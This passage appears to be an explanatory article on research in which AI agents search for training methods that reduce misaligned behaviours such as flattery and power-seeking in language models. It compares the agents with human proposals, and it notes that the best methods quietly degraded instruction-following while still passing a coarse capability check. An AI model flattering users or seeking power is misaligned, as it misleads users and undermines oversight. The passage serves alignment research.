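A method that raises a benchmark score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers averaged the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, compared with 50% under the arithmetic mean, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero.

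This score is much more informative than a list of defects because it measures how far a method has come from the baseline and how far it could still go. It also puts an upper limit on regret, since a method that closes 30% of the gap can fall short of the best available method by at most the remaining 70%. But there may be no method that reaches the maximum score in 30 minutes of training. As with the bag, someone has to find a much better method to show that one exists.

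For comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. They received 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from earlier attempts and submit the best of roughly 150 methods, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model's other abilities were intact. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

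Many of the agents' 150 methods were also alike. The same basic approach was used in 98% of the methods they proposed for flattery and 95% of those for power-seeking. When the researchers required more original methods for these two behaviors, the scores were as good or better. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the more original method was much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery. So at least for power-seeking, the ordinary search had missed a better method that the agents could find.

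In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, to 65% in about 60 hours. The comparison here was more demanding: the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. From that second score, a reader knows that a model of this kind can reach at least 72%, and not only that 65% is below the maximum.

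The scores cover only what the researchers chose to measure. In the main experiment, the best methods for all ten behaviors made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions, sometimes by 10 points or more, but the check on other abilities was too coarse to reject them. The agents also have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks while the agents search for methods, so people would still decide which failures most deserve the effort.
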